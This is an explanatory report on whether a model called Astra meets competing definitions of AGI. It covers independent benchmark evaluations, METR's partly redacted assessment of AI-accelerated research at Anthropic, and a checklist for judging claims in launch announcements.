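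Sources disagree about whether Brockman defined AGI. According to The Next Web, he used the Charter's definition, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans. That is not the Charter's wording. The AGI Society, however, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by talking to it. He was even more impressed by Turing's proposal to build a "child machine" that learns from rewards and punishments, because nobody could write down all the rules such a machine would need. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that on launch day he also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated".

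These remarks support training general learning systems reasonably well, but they are weaker support for dating AGI to Astra. The AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests, and for Turing's test it lists evidence from earlier GPT models. If that test defined AGI, the AGI era would have begun before Astra.

The tests compared here were proposed over several decades. Some require a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Nilsson's employment test asks whether a machine can do the jobs people do. The Lovelace Test asks whether a system can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Outsiders could hardly apply that test to Astra, because they don't know the design. OpenAI's engineers might find it too easy to pass, since nobody can fully trace how a large network produces a particular sentence.

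Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition used. The AGI Society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will attempt almost anything a user can put into words | Yes | The first large language models also did |
| Passes for human in conversation | Probably | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
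| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not established | No GDPval score, and 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not established | Matches human efficiency on one family of games |
| Learns and reasons better than people after reading far less | No | Pretraining uses more text than anyone could read |

The last definition follows Joscha Bach's description of a truly intelligent system. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could have done himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Speed alone might be enough to meet a definition based on economic work, but it would not resolve his objection about creativity.

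ARC Prize's games provided the most striking evidence for the claim that Astra is AGI, but ARC Prize itself declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that the games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for it.

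Some observers think the critics keep raising the standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The list comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and a system would have to complete at least eight of the tasks. The complaint is partly justified when someone drops a definition once a machine meets it, but it doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

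Whether a system is AGI may need more than a yes or no answer. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs, so a system can be general but mediocre. A newer DeepMind framework, described in Fortune (2026), would test systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. The resulting profile would show where a system falls short, and people who define "AGI" differently could still agree on it.

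### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Independent evaluators can run different companies' models under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. It also gave Astra 67 on its index of coding agents, level with Opus 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1. These results are much less dramatic than the ones OpenAI emphasised.

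But the index is an average, so Astra's total could stay the same despite large gains and losses on individual measures. The model hallucinated less but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning. The last result is compatible with OpenAI's near-perfect long-context scores because OpenAI's test mainly requires a model to find and reproduce an earlier passage, not to reason about it. Artificial Analysis then replaced the index with a harder version that has more private test sets. This makes cheating more difficult, but scores from the two versions are not comparable.

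Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a different method to combine benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It chooses these numbers so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one whose ability is one unit higher should score 73%. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. It works poorly when models have nearly solved a benchmark. A model four units above the difficulty should score 98.2% and one five units above should score 99.3%, so this one-unit improvement raises the score by only about one point, which chance could easily hide.

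Outside evaluators have no routine access to the strongest systems. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that adding Anthropic's internal models to the chart rules out the argument that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Someone who looks only at the company's public models could still make that argument.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

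METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic more closely than outsiders usually can. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

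METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
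| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra speed, a pace that doubled with AI's help would have risen by only about 20% without it. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica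 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of what developers claim. According to the redaction summary in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

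The published analyses alone are compatible with almost no acceleration (1.1 times) or with a near tripling. METR's firmer conclusion therefore relies on evidence the public can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would have been particularly useful for comparing architectures, because they might have shown how much progress came from better designs and training methods.

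METR disclosed some further problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. It states on its website that several of the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

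There is still some evidence that METR was independent, because it contradicted its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

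Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the point that progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training computation. If computation grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally:

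rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experimental computation^0.5

With the same computation, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra estimates about ten times after accounting for new ideas getting harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If the exponent for labour were 0.7, the range would be about 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of four to nine. The staff's estimates are weak support. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic survey of this kind for its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers from them.

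Publishing the evidence after a delay would be a reasonable compromise. Details that could help a rival in November 2026 may be little help a year later, but outside researchers could still use them to check whether METR's judgement was sound.

### Reading a launch announcement

In its post, OpenAI calls Astra "the world’s best computer use model". Its main evidence is that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for Sol and 70.2% for Opus 5. Readers can use six questions to help judge how much of the claim this evidence supports.

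1. What exactly did the developer test? OpenAI ran Astra in its research environment or through its programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. The score covers only the tasks that work without the internet and gives credit for partial success.
2. How much effort and time did the score take? It is the best at any effort setting. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. OpenAI gives no time for Opus 5.
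3. Did the strongest rival take the same test? Fable 5.1 has no score in this row. A footnote explains that Anthropic's system card for the model used modified tasks and grading, so its results were not comparable.
4. Is the lead larger than the noise? Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points, and OpenAI itself says that most evaluations vary by a few points. Its lead over Sol is 6.9 points.
5. Could the model have seen the tasks? This version of the test dates from August 8, less than four weeks before launch, which left little time to train on anything new in it. Older tasks could still have been in the training data.
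6. Who else has checked? The test's creators reproduced the scores for the Claude models. Astra's score is OpenAI's own.

There is good evidence that Astra uses a computer better and faster than Sol. The evidence is too thin to establish that Astra is the best in the world at computer use, because its lead over Opus 5 is within the usual noise and the comparison leaves out Fable 5.1. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture, so the evidence also gives no reason to prefer it.
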